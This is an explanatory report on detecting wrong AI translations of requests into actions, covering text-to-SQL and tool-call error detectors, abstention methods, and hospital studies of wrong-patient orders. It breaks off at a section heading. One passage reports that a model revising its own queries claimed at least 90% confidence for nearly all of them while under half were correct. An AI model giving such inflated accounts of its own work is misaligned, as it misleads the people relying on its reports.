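Software can detect some wrong translations before they run if it reads the request as well as the action. The methods researchers have tested still miss many errors or raise many false alarms. Most of the evidence comes from database queries. The usual measure of a detector there is its AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen correct query above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The best detector tested in *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?* (Richardson, 2026) reached 0.82.

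### The model's own confidence

A model can state its confidence as a number, or software can read the probabilities the model gave to the tokens it wrote. In the example of Mrs. Ortiz's knee, the model gave "right" a probability of 0.6. A rule that held back any order in which a key value had a probability below 0.9 would have stopped this one. Constrained decoding would have raised the probability to 0.67, slightly overstating the model's confidence.

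A model's stated confidence barely helps to tell correct queries from wrong ones. In *Confidence Estimation for Text-to-SQL in Large Language Models*, Entezari Maleki, Pourreza and Rafiei (2025) asked four models to rate their own queries for BIRD questions, and the ratings had an AUROC of only 0.56 to 0.58, where 0.5 is chance. If a model is well calibrated, about 90% of the queries it rates at 90% are correct, but here the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 52 to 59 percentage points. Token probabilities worked much better, especially when the researchers counted only the tokens that affect a query's meaning, such as column names and conditions. With that restriction, the AUROC was 0.78 to 0.83 and the gap was 10 to 12 points.

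Asking a model to check its work first doesn't eliminate its overconfidence. Richardson had GPT-4o-mini review and revise its own queries. Its reported confidence was at least 90% for 99% of the revised versions, and 46.8% of them were correct.

Developers can reduce the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy by fitting a curve that converts raw scores into observed accuracy. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLMs for Text-to-SQL Parsing by Leveraging Sub-clause Frequencies*, found that this improved substantially on raw probabilities. But a curve that only stretches or squeezes the scores keeps them in the same order, so a wrong query that scored above a correct one still will.

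*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (Ye, Aichberger and colleagues, 2026) tested eight small open models on the Berkeley benchmark for tool calls. Scoring each call by multiplying the probabilities of all its tokens separated correct calls from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.76. These probabilities vary little because the format and the list of functions leave a model few choices. The average token had a probability of 0.97, compared with 0.71 when the same models answered factual questions.

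### Comparing several translations

Another method is to have the model translate the same request several times, with some randomness, and see how often the translations agree. Software can run the queries, group those that return the same result, and use the size of the largest group as a confidence score.

Software can generate several queries for the same question and check whether their results match. This doesn't require a known correct query, but it takes several model calls and can only be used before the real action if a trial run is harmless. Richardson generated eight queries per question and got an AUROC of 0.61 from matching results and 0.68 from matching text. Entezari Maleki and colleagues got 0.66 to 0.76 from matching results on BIRD.

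Matching results has the same weakness as execution accuracy, because queries with different meanings can return the same results on a single database. So Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, compared results on a suite of databases. Measured against SQL experts' judgments, the AUROC rose by 7.0 points for one model and by 1.5 for another, though the smaller gain could be due to chance.

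Agreement was least informative on simple queries, where Richardson found that the model's samples were often unanimous and wrong. In an example from Ye and colleagues, a model had to look up Rodin's sculpture *The Kiss* and added a year, 1882, that didn't belong in the call. All the sampled calls contained this mistake and differed only in details such as the type of quotation mark.

### Translating the action back

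Software can also translate an action back into plain language and compare the result with the request. In Mrs. Ortiz's case, the software would produce "X-ray of the right knee", but the request was for the left knee.

The description has to state what the action does rather than repeat the request. Machine translation researchers met this problem long ago. *INVAR-Agri* (2026) describes a bad translation of the idiom "tit for tat" that produced the original English when translated back, because the second translation reversed the first one's mistake.

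*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) uses two models to check a translation. The first describes the formal text without access to the request, and the second compares that description with the request. In one example, the request was to remove the front element of a list, but the formal version removed the last one. The first model correctly described the formal version as keeping "all elements except the last one", and the second detected the conflict.

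The test used 3,234 pairs of requests and formal texts, about a third of them harmless rewrites that a good checker should accept. It compared the two-model method with a single model that saw both texts and had the same list of harmless rewrites. On Lean statements, the single model caught 95.9% of the errors but wrongly disputed about 30% of the faithful statements, while the two-model method caught 88.4% and wrongly disputed about 13%. On program specifications in the language Dafny, the two-model method caught more errors than the single model, 94.5% compared with 92.3%, and wrongly disputed fewer faithful specifications, about 8% compared with 14%.

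When the researchers showed the first model the user's request, which had previously been hidden from it, the share of errors caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points, presumably because the model's descriptions began to echo what the user had asked for.

The method helps mainly when the judge is weak. With Gemini 3.7 Flash as the judge, a version of the method scored within a point of the single model. The test errors were mostly mechanical edits, such as negating a statement. Amster and colleagues cite an earlier comparison, using statements written by a model and labeled by hand, in which the direct judge clearly beat back-translation. That comparison is closer to real use, although it involved only one, older model.

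*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) goes one step further and translates the description back into formal language. A program can then check whether the two formal versions are equivalent. But this comparison leaves out the original request. If a model misreads "left knee" as "right knee", describes its order as "the right knee" and then turns that description into a second order for the right knee, the two orders match, though both are wrong. The paper therefore treats a match as necessary but not sufficient for a faithful translation.

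*FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) checks translations with a hand-built grammar of English instead of a second language model. The grammar derives the possible logical readings of a sentence, and a solver checks whether the model's formula is equivalent to one of them. "Every student read a book", for example, can mean that they all read the same book or that each read some book. If the search is incomplete, the software gives no verdict. When Clark and Katz used it to screen translations for logic problems, every answer the system then gave was correct. However, the software accepts any reading that the grammar allows. If a teacher meant that everyone had read the same book, a formula that allows different books would still pass.

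### A second model as judge

The most direct check is to show a model the request and the action and ask whether they match. Richardson did this with queries that GPT-4o-mini had written for 800 BIRD questions:

| Judge | AUROC |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o | 0.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 combined | 0.82 |

GPT-4o-mini's AUROC as a judge fell to 0.68 when a better model wrote the queries. The judges of Lean statements also did worse when the translators were stronger.

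Judges do especially badly when they review their own work. In *SQLENS*, Gong, Lei and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet whether queries from four systems built on the same model were correct. It caught 8% to 16% of the errors from three of the systems and 43% from the fourth, which made the most errors.

A company could train a smaller, cheaper judge on its own databases. Richardson's trained judges scored 0.77 to 0.80 on databases they had seen in training but only about 0.66 on new ones. In *TraceSQL* (2026), two trained judges accepted only 60% and 63% of BIRD's 1,534 gold queries. Those rejections can't all be false alarms, because Jin and Zhu found errors in about half of the BIRD questions they audited.

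*Gecko* includes two checks for tool calls. The argument validator combines schema rules with a language model that looks for values the tool's description rules out, such as a company name where the tool requires a stock ticker. It accepted all the correct arguments and caught every error that broke the schema, along with 63% to 71% of the errors in meaning, depending on the model. The paper says this model reads the user's task, but the model's published instructions leave the task out, so it still couldn't flag "right" in Mrs. Ortiz's order.

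The second check in *Gecko* does use the request. A model turns the request into a checklist, with items such as "the report is in the temp folder", and compares it with the outcome of a simulated run. On tasks that took several turns, the check accepted 91.3% of GPT-4o's successful solutions and rejected 87.5% of the failed ones, so it wrongly accepted one failure in eight. Because the run is simulated, a wrong call can't delete a real file or send a real email.

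### Signals from the data

Checking a query against the database can reveal a misreading. Gong and colleagues describe a question about how many women had opened accounts at the Jesenik branch. The system's query searched for "jesenik" in lowercase and for the gender "Female", which the database stores as "F", so it returned 0 instead of 26. Each filter looked sensible, but together they matched nothing, which is a good reason to recheck the query.

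The table shows how three of these signals performed on queries from three systems. In each cell, the first figure is the share of flagged queries that were wrong, and the second is the share of all wrong queries that the signal flagged.

| Signal | DIN-SQL | MAC-SQL | CHESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| A filter matches no rows | 96%, 47% | 76%, 8% | 81%, 11% |
| The result looks abnormal | 99.7%, 37% | 100%, 7% | 98%, 13% |
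| The model doubts its own query | 87%, 43% | 65%, 8% | 50%, 16% |

When the first two signals flagged a query, they were usually right, but they missed around nine in ten errors from the two better systems. Most wrong queries return rows, which helps explain why Richardson found that whether a query runs and returns rows predicts no better than chance whether it is correct.

SQLENS combines 14 signals, some from the database and others from a language model. It has no correct reference queries to learn from, so it estimates each signal's reliability from how the signals agree and disagree. It caught 45% to 49% of errors for three systems and 76% for DIN-SQL, far more than the model caught by reviewing its own queries. Between 53% and 63% of its flags were real errors for the first three systems, and 82% were for DIN-SQL.

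An empty result can also be the correct answer. *ModularSQL* (2026) reports that every query with an empty result on BIRD was wrong, but a query for late orders in a real database should return nothing if no orders are late. The paper's signals also caught only 35% to 43% of queries that return the right rows the wrong number of times, such as listing a customer twice. The paper notes that catching more would require working out whether the question calls for DISTINCT.

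Some systems look for missing conditions instead. *PV-SQL* (2026) uses rules to extract constraints from a question's wording and checks that the query contains matching SQL. Such a rule could require DISTINCT if a user asked for "different customers", but people often leave out the word "different". A filter can also be present in a call but have no effect, and Li and colleagues' three-call test can reveal this.

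### When checks share a mistake

Agreement among several translations of a request is good evidence that they are faithful to it only if they tend to make different mistakes. Suppose each of five translations has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors were independent, all five would be wrong only once in 100,000 requests. But if every error came from a confusing phrase that misled all five, they would all be wrong in 10% of requests, and five matching translations would be no more reliable than one. Researchers call such shared mistakes correlated errors.

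Combining models from different companies helps detect wrong translations. In Richardson's experiment, GPT-4o's and Claude's scores were only moderately correlated (0.43), and the two models together ranked queries better than either did alone. However, different models can still receive the same faulty input, such as a transcript with a misheard word.

Rules can share a source of error too. *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026) describes a system that checks a query before it runs and checks the result afterward, such as by confirming that the query applied the required filters. The checks rejected none of 140 correct queries. But in one set, 14 of the 86 answers that passed were wrong, and in another, 8 of 24 were. Both stages use the same definitions of the company's business measures, so a wrong definition can get past both.

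A model can also check its work several times without noticing that it misread the request. *ACTS-SQL* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user wanted products whose descriptions contained the word "Electronics", and the model assumed that the text had to match exactly. In later rounds it adjusted capital letters and spaces and made the match stricter, but it never reconsidered the assumption. The paper's system keeps alternative readings and can return to an earlier one. With GPT-5, the system raised accuracy on real users' queries at a ByteDance log service from 36.8% to 53.6%.

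### Few errors, many false alarms

Any alarm, like the judges' rejections of Lean statements, means less when errors are rare. Suppose a detector catches 80% of wrong actions and wrongly flags 5% of correct ones, and an AI system carries out 10,000 actions:

| | 2% of actions wrong | 0.2% of actions wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong actions | 200 | 20 |
| Caught | 160 | 16 |
| Missed | 40 | 4 |
| False alarms | 490 | 499 |
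| All flags | 650 | 515 |
| Share of flags that are real | 25% | 3% |

With the better translator, a reviewer has to check about 32 flags, rather than about four, to find one error, which can cause alert fatigue. For a quarter of the flags to still mark real errors at the lower error rate, the detector could wrongly flag only about 0.5% of correct actions.

A detector can look much more practical on a benchmark than it is in use, because benchmarks can contain a much higher share of wrong queries. For the simplest system in the SQLENS experiment, 58% of the flagged queries were wrong, but so were about 41% of all the system's queries. The published figures imply that SQLENS also flagged about 24% of the correct queries. With the same detection and false-alarm rates, SQLENS would flag about 2,480 of 10,000 queries from a system that got 2% wrong, and only about 97 of those flagged queries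 (4%) would be wrong.

False alarms matter less when responding to a flag takes little effort. Calling a second model is less disruptive than interrupting a busy clinician, so a developer could use a sensitive detector to select actions for a slower automatic check and send only those still in doubt to a person.

### Declining to act

A system can decline to act when it is unsure, instead of raising an alarm. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) distinguishes coverage, the share of requests that the system answers, from risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. A developer can adjust the balance between them by moving the threshold on a confidence score, whereas a model trained to abstain usually has one fixed balance.

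Answering fewer requests to gain accuracy can be worthwhile for tool calls. When Ye and colleagues' models declined the 30% of requests with the lowest confidence, average accuracy rose from just under 92% to 96% on the simplest requests, and from 79% to 86% on requests that needed several calls and offered a choice of functions.

Coverage falls sharply on harder database questions. Richardson's system got 55% of its queries wrong, and the table shows how many questions it could answer at three risk targets, using all the confidence signals together. The last column is a calculated upper limit on coverage, based on a bound that Liu, Qiao and colleagues cite. If a share μ of all queries is wrong and the target risk is α, even a perfect detector must decline (μ − α)/(1 − α) of the questions.

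| Target risk | Questions answered | Actual risk | Limit with a perfect detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9% | 14% | 56% |
| 30% | 27% | 24% | 64% |
| 40% | 58% | 38% | 75% |

When Richardson used only agreement among samples, no threshold met any of the three targets, because too many of the unanimous queries were wrong. GPT-4o-mini, which wrote the queries, was also weak by 2026 standards. A better model would make fewer errors and could answer more questions at the same risk.

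Some methods come with a statistical guarantee. In conformal risk control, a developer uses questions with known answers to choose a threshold that, on average, limits wrong answers to at most a set share of all similar questions. Refusals don't count as errors. The guarantee depends on how the developer decided which answers were correct.

Liu and colleagues tested this with a limit of 10%. They set the threshold the usual way, by counting a query as correct if its result matched the gold query's on one database. Two SQL experts then judged the answers without knowing how the software had marked them. They judged that one model answered 20.0% of questions wrongly and another 17.2%, about twice the limit. Marking the answers with a full test suite didn't fully solve the problem, since the experts rejected 15% to 18% of the answers that the suite had accepted. For a system that drafts medical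 orders, the clinicians who made the requests would take the experts' place, and the developer would have to ask them again whenever the requests or the tools changed much.

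## What makes a clinician notice a wrong order before it is carried out?

Clinicians know what they meant to order, so hospitals can catch some mistakes by getting clinicians to look at an order again before they sign it. In a randomized trial, retyping the patient's details prevented far more wrong-patient orders than clicking to confirm the details. Showing the patient's photograph may work about as well and takes no extra time, but the evidence for it is weaker.

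The table compares changes that hospitals have tried in their working systems. The results refer to retract-and-reorder events, in which a clinician cancels an order and soon places it for another patient.

| Change | Design | Size | Effect on events | Cost in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click to confirm the patient | Randomized trial | 901,776 ordering sessions across all groups | 16% lower | One click per session |
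| Retype the patient's initials, sex and age | Same trial | Same sessions | 41% lower | A few keystrokes per session |
| Confirmation screen with a 2.5-second delay | Before and after, with a comparison group | Five emergency departments | 30% lower, then 25% after two years | 4.2 seconds per session |
| One open chart instead of up to four | Randomized trial | 3,356 clinicians | No significant change | No measurable effect |
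| Two open charts instead of four | Before and after | 13 emergency departments | No significant change | Not reported |
| Patient's photograph in the record | Orders with and without a photograph | 2.6 million orders | 43% lower after adjustment | None for clinicians |
| More distinctive names for newborns | Before and after | One 50-bed unit | 36% lower | Not reported |

### Confirming the patient

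Adelman and colleagues randomly assigned 4,028 clinicians to one of two prompts or to neither. According to Columbia University's *Our Impact*, one prompt displayed the patient's name, sex and age when the clinician opened the order screen and could be dismissed with a single click, while the other blocked the order screen until the clinician typed the patient's initials, sex and age. The single-click prompt lowered the odds of an event by 16% (95% confidence interval 2% to 28%), and the typing prompt lowered them by 41% (29% to 50%).

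A clinician can click by reflex, but typing a patient's details requires recalling or reading them. Recalling them is probably the better check. A doctor who is thinking of Mrs. Ortiz but has another patient's chart open will type Mrs. Ortiz's initials, and the software can reject them because they don't match the chart. If the doctor copies the initials from the open chart instead, the software will accept them.

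The effect on real errors may have been larger than these figures suggest. About a quarter of retract-and-reorder events are false alarms, which a prompt about the patient's identity probably doesn't affect. If so, a 41% fall in events means real errors fell by about 54%. But events can also fall because clinicians notice fewer of their mistakes, and someone who has just confirmed the patient may be less inclined to check again after signing.

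*Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016) describes a similar prompt that a Bronx hospital later tried in its emergency department. Clinicians had to enter the patient's initials and year of birth, and the software blocked the order if they got these wrong twice. Events fell by 35%, but only from about six a week to four, over eight weeks. The published figures also imply that events elsewhere in the health system rose by at least half, so the counts were clearly changing for other reasons too.

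### What a short pause costs

In *Intercepting wrong-patient orders in a computerized provider order entry system* (2014), Green, Hripcsak and colleagues studied a confirmation screen in five New York emergency departments. According to The Hospitalist, the screen showed the patient's full name, date of birth and record number, and clinicians couldn't close it for the first 2.5 seconds. Wrong-patient order events fell from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000 orders. The fall remained when Green and colleagues compared the emergency departments with inpatients, so a general improvement across the hospitals is a less likely explanation.

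The screen added only about 2.1 minutes to a shift, NEJM Journal Watch reports. But most orders are for the right patient, so preventing one event took 1.5 hours of physicians' time, or roughly 1,300 confirmations at an average of 4.2 seconds each. Whether this is worthwhile depends partly on the type of order. Only 21% of the retracted orders were for drugs, while 41% were for diagnostic procedures and the rest were nursing and miscellaneous orders.

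### Photographs and open charts

A patient's photograph can show clinicians that they have the wrong chart open, without interrupting their work. In July 2018, a Boston emergency department began a campaign to photograph patients at registration and display the pictures at the top of their records. The equipment cost less than $1,600. Salmasian, Blanchfield and colleagues (2020), in *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record*, found 133 wrong-patient order events per 100,000 orders for patients with a photograph and 186 for patients without one.

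The patients weren't randomly assigned to have a photograph. Staff photographed fewer of the sickest patients, who were also less likely to be involved in a wrong-patient event. The simple comparison may therefore have understated the benefit. Adjusting for this and other differences raised the estimated reduction in odds from 28% to 43%.

The trend over time is harder to reconcile with such a large effect. During the campaign, the share of orders with a photograph rose by about 26 percentage points in a year. If photographs caused the gap of 53 events per 100,000 between the two groups, the overall rate should have fallen by about 14 per 100,000. The paper reports a fall of 0.19 per month, or about 2 in a year. Either photographs helped less than the comparison suggests or the paper gives the trend in the wrong units. A mistake is quite possible, because another estimate in the paper lies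 outside its own confidence interval.

In *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*, Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024) also found that photographs were associated with 40% lower odds of an event in a children's hospital system. Newborns may be hard to tell apart even in a photograph, but more distinctive names can help. Columbia University describes a unit where the odds of an event fell by 36% after it replaced names such as "Babygirl Jackson" with ones based on the mother's first name, such as "Wendysgirl Jackson".

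Limiting the number of open charts didn't help, though it seemed just as sensible. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Do Electronic Health Records Cause Patient Mixups?* describes a trial that randomly assigned clinicians to have one chart open at a time or up to four. There were 91 events per 100,000 ordering sessions with the limit and 88 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The trial was a weaker test than its size suggests, because clinicians who were allowed four charts had just one open in 66% of their sessions. But in emergency departments that share was only 35%, and the limit made no significant difference there either.

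The workplace mattered much more. Outpatient clinics had about 8 events per 100,000 sessions, while hospital wards had about 185. Adelman, who led the trial, suspects that having several charts open is mainly a sign of a busy workplace with many interruptions. This fits *Limiting the number of open charts does not impact wrong patient order* (2020), in which the odds of an event rose by about 2% with each additional patient per clinician.

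Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues (2026), in *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification*, report that some clinicians got around the limits by using a colleague's login or giving orders aloud. Clinicians also thought they worked more efficiently without the limits, although EHRIntelligence's *Restricted EHR Configuration Does Not Improve Clinician Efficiency, Study Finds* reports that the limits made no measurable difference. The American safety guide that Weatherford and colleagues helped revise no longer recommends a limit and now strongly recommends photographs.

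### Asking what a drug is for

Some drugs treat only a few conditions, so software can detect when a patient's record lists none of them. If a doctor orders metformin, a diabetes drug, for a patient with no recorded diabetes, either the record is incomplete or the order may be wrong. An indication alert then appears with a list of conditions the drug treats.

In *Indication Alerts Intercept Drug Name Confusion Errors during Computerized Entry*, Galanter, Bryson and colleagues (2014) examined 127,458 indication alerts at a Chicago hospital and its clinics. In 731 cases, a clinician dropped the order and placed one for a drug with a similar name within five minutes. Two reviewers looked for a plausible reason for the first drug and found none in 176 cases, which they counted as errors. Of these, 100 involved two forms of the same drug, fluticasone. In another 16, the clinician had selected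 metoprolol, a heart and blood pressure drug, before ordering metoclopramide, which treats nausea.

The hospital found 39 pairs of confused drugs, and 36 weren't on the most widely used list of confusing names. A rule based on that list would have missed those 36, but an indication alert doesn't depend on such a list. Galanter and colleagues think the alert works by giving the clinician a brief "time out" to consider the patient, the drug and the condition together.

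Lambert later tested the alerts in a health system in Chicago and another in New York, comparing the 33 weeks before they began with the 65 weeks after. Wrong-patient orders that clinicians abandoned before signing rose from 156 to 276 per 100,000 orders that qualified for an alert. Abandoned wrong-drug orders rose from 280 to 373.

Lambert counted these rises as a success because an abandoned order can be a mistake the clinician caught in time. But only about 25% of the wrong-patient abandonments are confirmed errors. If that share stayed the same, the alerts helped clinicians catch about 30 more wrong-patient orders per 100,000, or one in 3,300. Galanter and colleagues give a similar figure from earlier research, about one in 4,000.

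Wrong-patient retractions didn't change significantly, but the study could easily have missed a change. Because of a technical fault, Lambert had to calculate this rate from all completed orders for the drugs under study, and only 12.7% of them had triggered an alert. Even if the alerts had halved retractions among the orders that triggered one, the overall rate would probably have fallen by only about 6%. Wrong-drug retractions had been rising before the alerts and then leveled off.

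The before-and-after design leaves more serious doubts about the abandoned orders. The pandemic began during the study, which had no comparison group without the alerts. The alerts may also have changed which orders qualified. As clinicians added diagnoses to the records, fewer correct orders lacked a matching diagnosis, but wrong-patient orders would often still lack one. Qualifying orders fell from 13.1% to 11.0% of all orders clinicians began. That drop alone could have raised the wrong-patient rate from 156 to about 186, which would account for a quarter of the reported rise.

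Research on other alerts also gives reason for caution. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies. Alerts improved prescribing in 50 of the 56 non-randomized studies (89%), but in only 8 of the 13 randomized trials (62%).

### A second expression of intent

The reason a doctor enters for an order is evidence of intent that the order alone can't provide. Suppose a doctor wants metoclopramide for a patient's nausea but clicks on metoprolol. If the doctor also enters "nausea" as the reason, a rule that uses a simple table of drugs and conditions can detect the conflict. A reason that doesn't match anything in the patient's record can also reveal that the order is for the wrong patient.

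To get past such a rule, the doctor would have to make two separate mistakes that happened to agree. But indication alerts don't make the reason fully independent of the drug, because they offer conditions that match the drug the doctor has already selected. A doctor who clicked on metoprolol by mistake would see high blood pressure on the list but not nausea. The missing option might reveal the mistake, but a hurried doctor could pick one of the others. Reviewers in Lambert's project found that 88% to 90% of the diagnoses clinicians added were accurate. The inaccurate ones could make a later wrong order look justified. Asking for the reason before the doctor chooses a drug would reduce this problem.

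A reason also has to distinguish the right order from the wrong one. "High blood pressure" is so common that it would fit many of the patients who might receive the drug by mistake. "Acute knee joint pain" would fit an X-ray of either of Mrs. Ortiz's knees, but "fell on her left knee" would reveal an order for the wrong knee.

### When clinicians stop reading alerts

Clinicians dismiss most alerts about drug interactions. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites research in which they overrode 49% to 96% of these alerts, depending on the health system, with a median of 87%. It also describes a medical center whose doctors received an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of which later proved clinically insignificant. The center withdrew the system and redesigned it to show 75% fewer alerts.

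Frequent false alarms contribute to alert fatigue, according to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, but clinicians can also override an alert after considering it. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examines an alert for patients whose genes affect how they break down certain painkillers. Clinicians overrode it in 60% of cases where the patient had taken such a drug before, but in only 4% of cases where the patient hadn't, which suggests that many clinicians were reading the alert.

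Clinicians also didn't tire of this alert over time, overriding 40% of its warnings in both 2020 and 2024. This may be because it appeared only 2,361 times in those years. Green's confirmation screen appeared far more often, yet it kept most of its effect for two years. Its effect fell from 30% to 24.8%, which could reflect fatigue or changes in staff or workload.

Making an alert almost impossible to override isn't a safe solution. Bell and colleagues describe a trial of such an alert for a dangerous combination of the blood thinner warfarin and an antibiotic. The trial ended early because some patients got the antibiotic late and others accidentally stopped receiving warfarin.

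### Pharmacists and second checkers

Pharmacists review most hospital drug orders before anyone gives the drug. *Closed-Loop Medication Management with an Electronic Health Record System* lists what they consider, including the dose, the route, and the patient's kidney function, allergies and other drugs. These checks don't show whether the order is the one the doctor meant. Some urgent orders skip this review because waiting could harm the patient.

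A prepared dose is easier to check because the pharmacist can compare it with the order. Even so, in research Lambert cites, pharmacists missed a quarter of the 554 wrong-drug errors found among 140,755 doses prepared at a hospital.

Hospitals often require two nurses to check a high-risk drug before giving it. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on what leads nurses to do or skip this check. It cites a 2020 review that found too little evidence to say whether the check reduces errors. Of the three good studies in that review, one linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and the third measured only how often nurses did the check. In observational research, nurses did the required check for between about half and nearly all doses.

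A second check may add little if it isn't independent. If one nurse asks "10 milligrams, right?", the other hears the answer before looking. Each may also rely on the other to be careful, and a junior nurse may hesitate to question a senior one. In a simulation described in *Opioid Room of Horrors*, only 60% of participants noticed that the name on a patient's wristband didn't match the record. The median participant completed one of the seven items on the double-check list.

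Scanning the barcode on a patient's wristband is more reliable, but staff can get around it. Weatherford and colleagues report that some scan a copy of the wristband away from the bedside. The software accepts this scan, but it doesn't confirm who is in the bed. Even two careful nurses with a working scanner may miss a wrong-patient order, because they check the drug and the patient against the order, and both will match it if the doctor ordered in the wrong chart.

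### What carries over to AI systems

Confirmation prompts help clinicians because clinicians already know which patient or drug they meant. A model that has misread "left knee" as "right knee" has no correct version to check the order against unless it rereads the request, and it may misread it the same way again. A prompt is more likely to help if it goes to the person who made the request. For example, before an email agent sends a message to Alex, it could show the user the recipient's photograph and employer. We can't tell from the hospital results how well this would work, because the clinicians were checking their own orders, not a model's.

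A stated reason is much less useful for catching a wrong order if the same model writes both. Suppose Mrs. Ortiz hurt her left knee, but the model misreads this as her right knee. It may then order an X-ray of the right knee and give "right knee pain after a fall" as the reason. A rule that compares the two will find no mismatch, and the order will look better supported than it would without a reason.

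The second expression has to come from a source that the model's mistake can't affect. The clinician could tap the painful knee on a diagram, or the software could use a note that a nurse wrote before the consultation. A simple rule could compare the side given there with the side in the order. A second model that extracts the reason from the same transcript would be less independent.

The time a pause takes for each mistake it prevents also depends on how often the system is wrong. Green's screen took 1.5 hours of physicians' time to prevent one event when there were about 2 events per 1,000 orders. If an AI system made ten times as many mistakes and its users caught the same share of them, the same screen would take about nine minutes per mistake prevented. If the system later improved to 2 mistakes in 10,000 orders, that time would rise to 15 hours.

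## Can people spot a wrong translation when they are shown it?

People often miss a wrong translation when software shows them the query, an explanation of it or a plausible result. In small experiments, they did better when the software found an example where two readings of the request gave different answers and asked which answer was right. The person who made a request knows best what it meant, but may not be able to read the resulting action, and may stop reading carefully if they have to approve too many actions.

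### Explanations, diagrams and dialogue

Ning, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors*, compared several ways to help people correct a query. They recruited 26 people, from SQL beginners to experienced users, and gave them queries that AI systems had gotten wrong on the Spider benchmark. The participants had 45 minutes to fix as many as they could. For each query, the software randomly assigned one of four conditions:

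- **Direct editing.** The participant changed the SQL without any help.
- **Explanation.** A tool called DIY explained the query step by step in plain language and showed intermediate results. Its menus let the participant change which column a word referred to.
- **Diagram.** A tool called SQLVis drew the tables and the connections between them.
- **Dialogue.** A chatbot called MISP asked about parts of the query and revised it.

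The three tools made no significant difference to accuracy (p = 0.82) or overall speed. On easy queries, direct editing was the fastest, averaging 32 seconds per correct repair, compared with 96 for the dialogue.

*SQLucid* (2024) reports much better results for a tool of the same name. The tool uses fixed grammar rules to turn each part of a query into a sentence, so the explanation describes what the query really does. Users can click on a step to see its intermediate result, or rewrite the step in their own words, and the tool will change the query to match.

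In one example, a user asks about flights in the first quarter of 2022, and the explanation includes the step "Keep the records where month is January". The user can see the mistake and change the step to cover January to March. The query also ignores the year, which is harder to spot because the user has to notice that no step mentions 2022.

Thirty university students, half of whom had never used SQL, tried SQLucid, DIY and MISP for ten minutes each. The table compares the two experiments:

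| Help available | Ning and colleagues: wrong queries fixed | *SQLucid*: completed tasks that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Direct editing | 55% | Not tested |
| Explanation with menus (DIY) | 56% | 67% |
| Diagram (SQLVis) | 60% | Not tested |
| Dialogue (MISP) | 53% | 56% |
| Editable explanation (SQLucid) | Not tested | 85% |

The percentages in the last column leave out tasks that participants skipped or didn't reach. Of all eight tasks in a session, participants got about 5.6 right on average with SQLucid, 3.5 with DIY and 1.6 with MISP.

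### Why the experiments disagree

All the queries in Ning and colleagues' experiment started out wrong. In the SQLucid experiment, the first query was already correct in 48% of tasks with either tool, so participants could often succeed by accepting it. This may explain why DIY scored higher there, but it can't explain why SQLucid beat DIY, since the rate was the same for both.

A more likely reason for SQLucid's lead is that it made mistakes easier to fix. Its users could add, delete or rewrite any step, whereas DIY's menus could replace a column but couldn't add a missing condition. Most of Ning and colleagues' participants found DIY useful for identifying errors, but half said it didn't help them repair the query.

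The SQLucid experiment doesn't show that the tool is better than direct editing, because no group edited the SQL without help. Ning and colleagues did include such a group, but they also counted a task as direct editing if the participant ignored the assigned tool. Experts ignored the DIY tool in 47% of cases and novices in 14%, so the experts may have raised the score for direct editing.

A second SQLucid experiment, with eight people, tested which features mattered. Accuracy was 84.3% with the full tool and 81.6% with only the editable explanation. With so few people this is weak evidence, but it suggests that the editable explanation provided most of the tool's benefit.

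Users can still miss an error if they don't know how the database stores its values. In *SQLucid*, the first author completed 100 tasks with the tool and got 89 right. In one of the failures, the query searched for people whose citizenship was "French", but the database recorded it as "France".

### Results that look right

In *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (2025, since revised), Ipeirotis and Zheng tested whether people who know SQL do better with an AI system than without one. Ten participants wrote queries by hand, and ten used a commercial system built on GPT-4o. Both groups answered the same 12 questions from the BIRD benchmark, and the AI group could read and edit the generated SQL.

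The AI group spent 31% less time per question but got only 46% of the answers right, compared with 64% for the group working by hand. With 20 participants, the difference in accuracy could be due to chance (p = 0.08), and the 95% confidence interval runs from 39 points worse with the AI to 2 points better. One AI user's system timed out on 11 of the 12 questions, and excluding that person raises the AI group's score to 50%. The groups produced about the same number of correct answers per hour, 4.6 with the AI and 4.2 by hand.

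Most of the wrong answers were silent failures, 34 of 65 in the AI group and 26 of 43 in the other. One question asked how many authors were named Adam. Four of the ten AI users submitted a query that looked for "Adam" anywhere in the name, so it also counted Douglas Adams and others with that surname, and returned 39 instead of 21. A list of the matching names would have made the mistake much easier to see than the number did.

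Participants' positive remarks did not reliably indicate a right answer. Ipeirotis and Zheng had usable recordings of 11 people thinking aloud, only four of them from the AI group. When AI users said something positive during a task, their answer was right 57% of the time, compared with 38% when they didn't, a difference that could easily be chance. In the other group, the figures were 65% and 67%. Some of the remarks were about intermediate steps, so they don't directly measure confidence in the final answer. Confusion was a better warning sign, as AI users got 31% of answers right on tasks where they sounded confused and 67% on the others.

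A current model would probably write fewer wrong queries than GPT-4o, but the experiment can't show whether people would be better at catching the mistakes that remained. Each question also came with a hint that named the relevant columns and operations, so the task was less ambiguous than much real work.

### Asking about a case where the readings differ

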